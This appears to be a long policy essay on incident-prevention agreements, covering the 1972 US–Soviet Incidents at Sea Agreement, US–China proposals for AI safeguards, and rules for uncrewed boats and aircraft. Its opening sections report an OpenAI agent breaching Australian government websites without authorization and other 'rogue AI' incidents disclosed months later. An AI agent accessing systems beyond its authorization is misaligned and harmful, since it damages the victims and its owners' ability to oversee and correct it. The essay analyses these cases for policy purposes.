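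The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it occurred, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the team emailed the responsible agency's address for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate and give a full account first, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

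Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by phone and made the breach public on 24 September. The government closed the portal, moved its data and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency. It also set up an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. OpenAI promised money for Australian cyber defenses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The company also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned.

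The case is good evidence that an agent's owner may not know what it has done. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two "critical" incidents that OpenAI likewise did not discover or disclose until months later. A military might monitor its agents more closely, but it would also have reasons to run them with little outside contact. If two rival governments telephoned each other ten minutes after such an incident, quite possibly neither would know the facts.

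The case is much weaker evidence of how a rival would react. OpenAI is a company from a friendly country, its agent did no serious damage, and no automated defense struck back. Australia learned of the breach months later, when it was not in a crisis. If it had found a Chinese military agent in the same portal, it would have had far more reason to suspect that someone had asked the agent to break in.

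OpenAI's account was easier to believe because it reported the breach before Australia had noticed it, which a spy has little reason to do. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an intrusion was accidental, and that rivals report 50 percent of undetected accidental intrusions but only 2 percent of undetected deliberate ones. A report then raises the estimate to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.02), or about 96 percent. In the earlier invented example, a claim of malfunction made after an attack raised the estimate only to 53 percent.

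Prompt notice would therefore be valuable between rivals, but a military would give up more by providing it than OpenAI did. OpenAI told Australia which weakness its agent had exploited. An intelligence service that did the same would lose a way into the rival's network, and if its agent had strayed from an authorized spying mission, the notice might also expose that mission.

### When leaders have minutes

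In September 2026, two participants in a US–China expert dialogue published proposals to address a much faster version of this problem. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened the dialogue since 2019, and its work helps inform official discussions. The two experts warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

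Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same term to justify different levels of autonomy.

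A rule about who may start an attack doesn't ensure that software will follow it. OpenAI had not authorized its agent to break into anything either. The rule could even make an accident more dangerous, because if X has promised that only people can start such attacks, Y may conclude that a person started this one. The promise would be safer if both sides also agreed in advance that a breach might be a malfunction and that they would consult before responding.

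One government could use Jiang's proposed hotline between the two militaries to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. A government could probably say only the last of these honestly within minutes.

A hotline also works only if someone answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. In her account, Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington has since announced plans for an official line for AI incidents. But no hotline can help much if software has already retaliated. Requiring human approval for retaliation would do more to give officials time, and either country could adopt that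 rule alone.

### The dispute over an incidents agreement

Several people have suggested a version of the 1972 US–Soviet naval agreement for networks. Vladimir Putin offered to negotiate one with the United States in September 2020. Western commentators largely dismissed the offer, partly because Moscow wanted to treat unwelcome information as a kind of attack.

Bahney and colleagues argue that the model does not fit computer networks. Ships meet on the high seas, which belong to nobody, but every computer is in some country and belongs to someone. A captain can see a rival's ship turn toward him or train its guns. Intruders in a network hide, and they do not threaten each other by showing their malware. Two intruders who meet in a network are also unlikely to cause the kind of damage that colliding warships would. Bahney and colleagues add that the 1972 agreement came out of détente, a period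 of improving relations, and that nothing similar existed among the United States, China and Russia in 2021.

They consider deliberate behavior the main problem anyway. China's theft of trade secrets, North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures and Russia's tolerance of ransomware gangs were not misunderstandings, so better signals would not have prevented them. That is a convincing reason not to expect an incidents agreement to make networks peaceful, but a weaker reason to reject one that deals only with accidents, since the 1972 agreement did not end naval rivalry either.

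Naval officers and cyber operators also have different professional cultures. Naval officers learn the same international collision rules, and an American captain and a Russian one can usually agree on what counts as bad seamanship. Cyber operators have few chances to form such a consensus because they work in secret, many of them for intelligence agencies. Klimburg observes that the commands responsible for offensive cyber operations have few, if any, regular meetings with one another.

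His case for an agreement starts from the similarities. Attribution can be difficult at sea as well, especially with submarines, and both navies and cyber forces have to operate among civilian traffic. He goes through the 1972 text and looks for an equivalent of each provision:

- Instead of defining a "cyber weapon", states would define forbidden effects, such as interfering with a service.
- Eleven voluntary norms that UN members have endorsed would serve as the common baseline that the collision rules provide at sea.
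- The ban on simulated attacks would become a limit on leaving behind files that have no purpose except preparing an attack.
- The ban on shining searchlights at a ship's bridge would become a limit on excessive scanning of a rival's networks, which can make a defender fear a serious attack.
- A spy would have to avoid forcing the victim into harmful emergency measures, such as taking a foreign ministry offline while citizens abroad need its help.

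Some of these equivalents are better than others. A captain knows when a searchlight is blinding him, but scanning is constant on the internet, and nobody has agreed how much is excessive. The limit on forcing emergency measures is also hard to apply, because a spy cannot know how the victim will react. Defining effects looks more promising, since a government can see that its port has stopped working even if it can't identify who stopped it.

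Klimburg also borrows "special caution areas" from a 1989 US–Soviet agreement. Both sides would agree on particular systems, such as nuclear command networks, and prohibit all cyber activity in them. Defenders would then not have to distinguish spying from preparation for attack, because neither would be allowed. But each side would have to give up intelligence it values highly, identify some of its most sensitive systems to the other, and trust that the other was not spying undetected.

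Since 2021, AI agents have weakened one argument against an agreement, that accidental damage is unlikely. That view was reasonable when people directed most operations step by step. The Medicare agent went somewhere its owner had not sent it, and a similar agent with permission to disrupt systems could do more than copy files. Secrecy and daily espionage remain as great an obstacle as before, because no rule can require a state to act visibly in a network it does not admit to having entered.

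### What could carry over

Rules about distance, signals and maneuvers have no good equivalent in computer networks, but notification and a contact line do, because neither requires the two sides to observe each other or stop spying. Regular meetings between cyber commands could also carry over and would help the contact line work. The United States and Russia set up a cyber hotline in 2013 and used it only once, in 2016, with little effect. Klimburg thinks a hotline can be ineffective without regular links below the political level.

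He also recommends an escalation ladder for unanswered messages, with a named contact at each level up to a government minister. OpenAI's Medicare email went unread for a day and a half, which shows why this matters even between friendly parties. A ladder that moved up one level every 15 minutes would reach the fifth contact in an hour.

The two sides would also need to agree on what requires a notice. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law on advanced AI mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, which could be too late between rivals. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues favor reporting before any confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody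 can see both the source of the risk and its result. A runaway military agent could easily meet all three conditions, including the third, because its owner has the agent's records and the victim has the damaged system.

A short list of triggers would be easier to apply in a crisis than a general test of severity. The list might include an agent entering a nuclear command network, operators losing the ability to stop an agent, and an agent disrupting a civilian service in another country. The first notice would need to state only which system was affected, that the government had not ordered the operation, and whether the agent was still running. A full explanation could follow.

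## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and how well it worked

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships crowded each other at sea and sometimes collided. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) gave their crews a short set of rules and their admirals a regular way to complain. Klimburg tried to adapt it for computer networks, where the problem is much less visible. People who propose rules for uncrewed craft often start from INCSEA, so it matters how much danger it removed.

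### How the two navies came to negotiate

The deadliest encounters of the early Cold War took place in the air. In the 1950s, American aircraft flew along and sometimes across the Soviet border to detect Soviet radars, and Soviet forces shot down some of the aircraft. More than a hundred airmen died in this period, according to *Incidents at Sea* (McKinney, 2019), a review of naval historian David Winkler's book of the same name. The flights became rarer after 1960, when satellites took over much of the work.

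By then the rivalry was moving to the sea. The US Navy fired a Polaris missile from a submerged submarine in July 1960, and Moscow responded by giving its navy a higher priority. At first the Soviets relied on spy ships disguised as trawlers, which harassed American ships and sometimes collided with them. The spy ships were unarmed, so there was little risk of a battle. In the second half of the decade, Soviet warships began harassing American ships too. In the Sea of Japan in 1967, warships of the two navies scraped hulls and steered at each other to see which would turn away first. The Federation of American Scientists also reports that planes passed close to one another and that ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening moves.

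The United States proposed talks on the "safety of the sea" in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. In the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith singles out two serious collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971. Soviet leaders apparently feared that one of their young, inexperienced officers might start a confrontation between the superpowers.

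The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972, for nine days each time. During the week of the Moscow round, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit the Soviet Union the following May, which gave the negotiators a deadline. John Warner, the US secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

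### What crews had to do

Ships near each other had to stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision and to follow the international collision rules, which sailors call the Rules of the Road. When two ships' paths cross, those rules make one of them give way while the other holds its course and speed, so each captain can predict what the other will do. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, sets out the more specific duties:

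- Ships must not disrupt the other navy's formations, and must avoid maneuvers in busy areas with marked traffic lanes.
- A ship that is watching the other navy must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships it watches. To embarrass a ship, in this old nautical sense, is to hamper its movements.
- Ships must not obstruct a vessel that is launching or landing aircraft or taking on supplies at sea. Such a vessel has to hold a steady course and can't easily dodge.
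- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, launch objects toward the other side's ships, or shine lights at their bridges.
- Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with great caution. They may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.

Other provisions reduced guesswork. Crews had to signal their intentions using the international code or signals the two navies had agreed on. Ships had to signal before launching or landing aircraft, and warn others when submarines were exercising nearby. Each navy also had to announce by radio, usually three to five days ahead, any planned activity that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test.

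The ban on simulated attacks helped by making a threatening act a more reliable sign of a real attack, without taking weapons away from either side. Suppose crews aim at a rival 200 times to practice or intimidate for every time they mean to fire. A captain who sees a gun swing toward the ship then has a 0.5 percent chance of facing an attack (1/201). If the ban cuts the 200 false threats to two, the chance rises to 33 percent (1/3). The captain faces far fewer alarms but has more reason to act on each one. An unintended breach is therefore more dangerous under the ban than before, although such breaches should be much rarer.

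After an incident, the US Navy was to send information to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet Navy was to send it to the American naval attaché in Moscow. Because these attachés were naval officers posted to an embassy, complaints went from one navy to the other without passing through the foreign ministries. Delegations were also to meet within a year of the signing, and every year after that, to review how the rules were working. The first review led to a protocol, signed in May 1973, in which both countries promised not to simulate attacks on each other's civilian ships.

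### What the negotiators left out

The agreement sets no fixed minimum distance for ships or aircraft. The Soviets wanted one, but the Americans refused. Moss, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that the Soviets gave way in return for a promise to revisit the question. The agreement set up a committee to study whether fixed distances were practical, but the two countries still disagreed 45 years later.

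There are reasonable arguments for and against a fixed distance limit. Radar can show whether a plane came within 500 meters, but whether it stayed "well clear" is a matter of opinion. However, a distance that is safe for a slow ship on a calm day may be dangerous for a jet in fog, and a pilot can repeatedly fly exactly at the limit without breaking the rule. A fixed limit would probably also have kept American ships and planes farther from the Soviet forces they wanted to observe. Moss thinks the case for fixed distances has become stronger, because modern sensors measure them easily and a captain who sees a jet approach low and fast has only seconds to judge its intent.

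Smith records that the United States also insisted on leaving out rules for submarines that meet each other. Submarines depend on staying hidden, and a duty to signal to a rival would reveal them. The agreement covered only the high seas, not territorial waters. The US–Soviet text has no rule on lasers, although Raynova notes that later agreements on the same model between other countries usually include one.

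### One complaint, from incident to review

In the spring of 1980, the US Navy sent the landing ship Harlan County to observe Soviet antisubmarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes what followed:

1. Between 11 and 18 April, by the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times.
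2. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin.
3. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.
4. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review, due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already thought about postponing or moving it because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.
5. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand new negotiations. Cifrino also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations.
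6. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule and raised the Harlan County incidents there. The Americans declined the usual lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

This case is better evidence that the procedure survived a crisis than that it changed anyone's conduct, because two of the eight alleged violations came after the protest and Winkler does not report what the Soviet side conceded in Moscow.

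A later complaint had a clearer result. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island on 1 September 1983, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. In *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the American commander in the Pacific recalls telling the Soviets to "cut it out, and they did." An American admiral found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory at the 1984 review.

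Both navies made changes after the annual meetings. In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that the United States had raised patterns of Soviet harassment at the meetings "and those practices stopped." He also said the US Navy had changed its procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers near exercises. This second claim is especially believable because it was mildly awkward for his own side.

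### How far incidents fell

The published evidence that incidents declined consists mostly of general judgments. Lehman observed in 1985 that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Winkler writes that they fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, and McKinney, summarizing Winkler's book, describes a dramatic fall in their number and severity. None of these statements includes yearly counts. According to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*, the book also lists some 250 adversarial encounters, but a historian can list only cases that left a record.

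Even a full set of official counts could miss incidents that crews didn't report. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), an order to its commands, acknowledges that crews were underreporting incidents with Russia and that this weakened the American position at the annual consultations. The order notes that an encounter can break the agreement even if it seems safe and professional. Crews may also fail to report a simulated attack from beyond visual range.

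Poor reporting could bias a comparison with the 1960s in either direction. In 1972 crews got their first agreed list of forbidden acts to check encounters against, along with a yearly meeting at which reports were useful, so they may have reported more of what happened after that. In that case the real decline was larger than the recorded one. But if crews came to treat small breaches as routine, the real decline was smaller. Lehman, Winkler and McKinney all report a large fall, and no named official or historian has disputed it, so it was probably real, though its size is unknown.

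The American and Soviet fleets faced off in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, less than a year and a half after the agreement was signed. *Cold War at Sea*, the dissertation on which Winkler based his book, calls the war the agreement's first major test and concludes that the agreement passed. That is a fair description of the outcome, but the rules were only partly responsible for it, since both governments also feared a nuclear war. At most, the agreement made a captain less likely to mistake a frightening maneuver for the start of an attack.

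Serious breaches continued. *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves, 1993) reports that Soviet warplanes staged more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea in August 1979. In February 1984, Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of the destroyer David R. Ray, and a helicopter came within thirty feet of its deck. American officials called this a violation of the agreement's spirit.

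### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

On 12 February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately ran into two American ships, the cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron, off the coast of Crimea. The American ships were there to assert the right of innocent passage, which under the law of the sea lets a foreign ship cross a country's territorial waters if it does nothing to threaten that country. The United States held that warships needed no permission for this. Soviet rules from 1983 confined foreign warships to certain routes, none of which were in the Black Sea. The same two American ships had made a similar passage in March 1986, and the Soviet Union had protested but made no contact with the ships.

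This time, Soviet crews gave clear warnings by radio. One told the Caron that the "extreme measure is to strike your ship with one of ours". At 10:02 a.m., a small frigate hit the Caron's side and scraped its paint. A minute later, the larger frigate Bezzavetny steered into the Yorktown, losing its anchor and damaging two of the cruiser's missiles. The American ships held their course and left Soviet waters within two hours. Soviet officers later said that nobody had thought of using weapons, and that American sailors had stood on deck smiling and filming.

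The CIA judged that the decision had probably come from "the highest political level" and that Soviet leaders may have regarded minor collisions as a firm but measured response. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also called the decision political. Pentagon officials told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that they could not recall a similar case of deliberate bumping in the Black Sea.

The Caron reported an INCSEA violation, but the agreement applied only on the high seas, and Carlucci testified that the ships had been in innocent passage through Soviet territorial waters. Better seamanship rules would not have prevented the collisions anyway, because the Soviet captains had orders to cause them. The damaged missiles also show how easily a measured response can become something worse, since the officers who planned a light collision could not control exactly where the ships would touch.

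The navies' regular contact did help settle the matter. At that summer's INCSEA review, a Soviet admiral called such operations "unnecessarily provocative". His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. Diplomats worked on the legal dispute separately. In September 1989, the Soviets accepted the American reading of the law, and the two governments declared that all warships have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission. The United States then assured Moscow that it had no reason to keep testing that right in Soviet waters, and it stopped sending ships there to do so.

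### The 1989 rules on lasers and command networks

Carlucci had responded to the collisions in part by calling for better guidelines on dangerous encounters. On 12 June 1989, the two countries' highest-ranking military officers signed an agreement that covered their armies and air forces as well as their navies. The United Nations' text of the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) lists four problems that forces can face when operating close together in peacetime: unintended entry into the other side's territory, harmful use of lasers, obstruction in an agreed "special caution area", and interference with command and control networks.

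The laser rule requires troops to try to warn the other side before using a laser that could injure its personnel or damage its equipment. If troops believe a laser is endangering them, they must immediately try to contact the side they think is using it. That side must investigate and, if its laser could do harm, turn it off.

The rule on networks is similar but weaker. It covers any action that hampers, interrupts or limits the signals a military uses to control its personnel and equipment, if this could cause injury or damage. Jamming the link to a remotely piloted boat would plausibly qualify. The affected side may tell the other, which must act quickly to end the interference if it finds that its own activities are causing it. Neither side has to prove what the other intended, so a commander can stop the jamming without admitting to an attack. But the accused side investigates itself,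 and the other side cannot check its findings.

Officials on both sides said the pact dealt only with unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. The pact was not meant to prevent another case like the Korean airliner, which a Soviet pilot had shot down on purpose.

### Why the two navies kept to it

The usual explanation of INCSEA's success comes from Winkler and from Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist who described it in 1985 as a quiet success for arms control. On this account, the agreement worked because the navies had similar reach, officers ran the process, the public paid little attention, and both sides already knew most of the rules.

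In the 1950s, the US Navy had no serious competitor at sea. By 1972, Soviet ships operated around the world. Raul Pedrozo, an American naval lawyer excerpted in UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, calls the Soviet fleet "a true global blue water navy", meaning one able to operate far from home. Because the two navies had similar reach, each could harass the other and had ships of its own to protect, so a rule against obstructing ships on the high seas protected Soviet crews too.

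The officers who met each year had professional reasons to keep the agreement going. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet Navy valued it because it set the navy apart from the other Soviet services and let it deal directly with the Americans. Personal relations also mattered. Before the first review in 1973, an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, his American host, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was.

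Winkler concludes that these navy-to-navy channels changed behavior more than ordinary diplomacy did. But the Harlan County case gives reason to doubt that leaving matters to officers was always best. In 1980 the admirals favored or at least considered delaying the review, and a Pentagon lawyer's argument kept it on schedule.

Low publicity made it easier to admit fault. The agreement attracted much less attention than the nuclear arms treaties Nixon signed at the same summit, and the reviews were private. Mustin could agree with a Soviet admiral that American operations had gone too far, which would have been much harder at a press conference.

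Because the rules were familiar, the delegations could keep their arguments to narrow questions, such as whether a certain ship should have given way. Other governments evidently found the model useful. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven more NATO countries with similar agreements, beginning with Britain in 1986.

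Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is less impressed. In a talk that the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* summarizes, Zhang drew on American government records to argue that both governments prioritized reducing incidents in ways that suited their other military plans. In his view, the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension between them. Its omissions fit this account. The United States kept the agreement from restricting its submarines or setting fixed distances for its surveillance. The 1988 dispute took place in territorial waters, which the agreement did not cover.

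Zhang's findings are consistent with the claim that the rules worked, since two governments can each bargain for terms that suit them and still end up with fewer collisions. But his account undermines the idea that the agreement grew out of a shared wish for safety that outweighed military advantage. The negotiators left out rules that would have made either side give up something it valued.

Both historians also depend heavily on American evidence. McKinney complains that Winkler interviewed almost every important American but used virtually no Russian sources. It is therefore unclear whether Soviet officers accepted that they were usually at fault, or whether Moscow used some incidents to send messages. Zhang's argument, as the Wilson Center summarizes it, also rests on American records.

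### Better rules, better relations or fewer encounters

The agreement came into force during détente, which may have been necessary to get it signed and may itself have reduced incidents. But détente can't be the only reason incidents stayed low, because they didn't return to their old level when relations collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Confrontations increased in the 1980s, but in 1985 Lehman still described them as far less frequent than in the 1960s, and Winkler finds that the two forces' conduct remained correct and professional with small exceptions.

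The growth of the Soviet Navy doesn't explain the decline on its own either, because more ships at sea should have produced more encounters, as they had in the 1960s. The growth may have helped indirectly by giving Moscow a larger fleet to protect and more officers with experience at sea.

Incidents may have fallen because the ships met less often, and this explanation is harder to rule out. As Moss notes, Winkler attributed the incidents of the 1960s partly to the Vietnam War, which brought American and Soviet ships close together, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Winkler's dissertation also describes several calm years, followed by changes in American policy and strategy that brought the ships into contact more often. Suppose the two navies had 1,000 close encounters and 50 incidents in one year, and 400 encounters and 20 incidents a few years later. Incidents would have fallen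 by 60 percent, but each encounter would still have a 5 percent chance of an incident. Without records of how often the ships met, nobody can separate the effect of fewer encounters from the effect of the rules.

The best evidence that the rules worked is how each side responded to particular complaints. Soviet ships stopped interfering with the search for the airliner after a protest, and American fighters changed how they approached Soviet bombers after a review. Détente can't explain the first change, which happened at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, and a fall in the number of encounters would not explain either change.

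The later record with Russia is less encouraging. The two navies kept holding consultations, including one in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Yet Russian attack jets made repeated low passes over the destroyer Donald Cook in April 2016, and one flew within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter at more than 500 knots in February 2017. In 2016, Winkler called such behavior a rare hiccup. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) cites evidence that close-tracking incidents, which it defines as risky maneuvers by piloted ships or aircraft, have been growing more common.

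Contacts between NATO and Russian forces increased after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so some of this growth would have occurred even if crews had behaved as well as before. But pilots who repeatedly fly past a warship at low altitude do so deliberately. A rule against dangerous flying can restrain a reckless pilot whose superiors want to avoid trouble, but it has much less effect when superiors want the other side to feel threatened, as the Soviet captains' superiors did off Crimea in 1988.

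## What rules for uncrewed craft would say

Shugart points out that the Russian pilots who dumped fuel in front of an American Reaper drone in March 2023 would have violated the 1972 INCSEA agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as "manned" military craft, so it did not protect the drone. Several other rules have similar gaps.

### What existing rules cover

The international collision rules, or COLREGs, come closest to covering uncrewed boats. They apply to warships as well as merchant ships. Their definition of a vessel, quoted in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025), includes "every description of watercraft" that can serve as transportation on water and does not mention a crew. A lawyer could still argue that a small boat carrying only its own camera and gun transports nothing and so is not a vessel.

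The duties in the COLREGs are harder for uncrewed craft to meet than the definition. Rule 5 requires a proper look-out "by sight and hearing". Fletcher and colleagues think a remote operator with cameras, radar and loudspeakers might satisfy this, but courts have held that relying too heavily on technology is poor seamanship. Shugart lists other parts that need amending, including lights, sound signals, distress signals, the role of the ship's master and the responsibility of remote operators.

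In April 2014, more than 20 Pacific countries agreed on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). Officers at the signing called it no more than a "rules of the road" manual (Rajagopalan, 2014, *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*). The code is voluntary and deals largely with how ships communicate. Shugart finds that it does not count uncrewed vessels as warships and offers no way to communicate with them. It mentions uncrewed aircraft, but CNAS expects it would need updating for fully autonomous ones.

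Later that year, the United States and China agreed on their own non-binding rules. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) concerns encounters between "naval vessels and military aircraft", but Shugart concludes from its definitions that it appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but there is no equivalent rule against blinding an uncrewed boat's cameras or jamming its data link. The memorandum also bars each side from boarding or salvaging the other's military vessels without consent, which would be a valuable protection for uncrewed boats if it covered them.

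A supplement, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015), deals with aircraft that meet in flight. Pilots are to follow its rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", a loophole that The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) noted. Aircrew are also asked to avoid uncivil language and unfriendly gestures. The drafters were plainly thinking of people in cockpits, and Shugart finds little in the supplement on how two uncrewed aircraft should interact.

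International air law does not fill the gap. The 1944 *Convention on International Civil Aviation* applies only to civil aircraft, though it forbids military aircraft to fly over another country's territory without permission. Most of the encounters that worry the two navies happen over international waters, where that ban does not apply.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first international code for autonomous civilian ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for now, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. In early 2024, CNAS had expected mandatory rules in 2028.

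IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships and explicitly excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on noncommercial service. The mandatory version will probably exclude them too, because IMO plans to attach it to a safety convention that has never covered warships. The code's definitions are still useful. For example, it defines a "fallback state" as a condition, chosen in advance, that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits.

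In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) argues that gaps like these let governments use uncrewed craft for harassment short of war with few legal consequences, and that governments doing so may misjudge how their rivals will respond. The paper surveys published work and does not count incidents, so it makes the danger plausible but does not measure it.

### Is an uncrewed boat a warship?

Warships have sovereign immunity, so other states may not board, search or seize them. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) gives the usual definition of a warship, which must carry the marks of its nationality, have a commissioned officer in command, and have a crew "under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed boat can carry the marks, and an officer ashore can arguably command it. On a generous reading,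 sailors operating the boat remotely might count as its crew, but that reading is hard to apply to a boat that runs itself.

A boat may not need to be a warship to have immunity. The manual defines an auxiliary vessel as one that the armed forces own or exclusively control and use for noncommercial government service, and the definition doesn't mention a crew. As Fletcher and colleagues explain, US Navy policy is also to claim immunity for all state-owned ships on such service, and a 2022 American handbook on naval law treats uncrewed systems as able to operate as ships.

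This argument works only if the craft is a ship or vessel, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines neither word. The United States and its closest intelligence partners mostly treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels. Britain registered 23 of them as vessels in 2021, and a Canadian court decided in 2002 that a craft can be a vessel with nobody on board. Fletcher and colleagues still find too little agreement to support a rule of customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. The practice of these five allies is also weak evidence of what China would accept. When a Chinese ship took the American glider in 2016, the Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel, while China's defense ministry called it an unidentified device.

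Contractors make the question harder. The company Saildrone has operated uncrewed boats in the Persian Gulf region for the US Navy. If a company owns and steers a boat, the Navy may lack the exclusive control that the manual's definition requires.

Legal status as a vessel also brings duties to show due regard for others and to help people in distress. The United States holds that uncrewed vessels still have a duty to help, though in practice an operator might only be able to alert a rescue service. Other states argue that uncrewed craft cannot assist anyone. A government weakens its case for giving its uncrewed boats the rights of ships if it excuses them from the duties.

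An incidents agreement could avoid the dispute by stating which craft it protects. For example, it could ban the seizure of any marked craft that either side's armed forces operate, with or without a crew. This would not require China to accept the American theory of immunity or the United States to give it up.

### Two proposals

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a 2021 report for CNAS. They offered it as a preliminary idea and drafted no treaty text. The agreement would set rules for autonomous systems that meet a rival's forces, especially at sea and in the air. States would also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas and set up a way to consult, possibly including a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but the two sides would have to write it down so that each knew what to expect.

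Besides INCSEA, the model for these rules is prize law, which European states developed over several centuries to regulate how ships captured one another in wartime. A captain at sea could not ask the government for instructions, so prize law settled in advance which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves, who could take the cargo and how to protect the crew. An uncrewed boat that has lost its data link cannot receive instructions either, so its owner also has to decide beforehand how it will behave.

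Shugart's 2024 plan for CNAS is more detailed, and an appendix gives draft wording for each of its three steps. First, the United States would declare that it will apply the 2014 memorandum, the 2015 supplement and CUES to uncrewed craft. Ideally, allies and partners such as Japan, Australia, Indonesia and the Philippines would make similar declarations about CUES. Next, American and Chinese officers would negotiate small changes to the existing agreements to cover uncrewed craft explicitly. The last step would add new rules, including radio frequencies for uncrewed craft and bans on blinding their sensors or arming them with nuclear weapons.

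Under the second step, both governments would also promise to follow existing international guidance as far as practicable while they wait for revised versions. That wait now looks long, and the new shipping code would not apply to their navies. Revised COLREGs would be more useful because warships have to follow them.

The plan lets either side exempt its uncrewed craft from the rules at any time, except from the nuclear ban. This makes the rules easier to accept, and a navy that announces a suspension at least warns its rival to stop relying on them. But announcing one during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. CNAS tried the measures in a tabletop exercise and concluded that governments might set them aside in a full-blown crisis. Shugart expects even the negotiations to be a "tough slog", Breaking Defense reported.

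### What the other side can check

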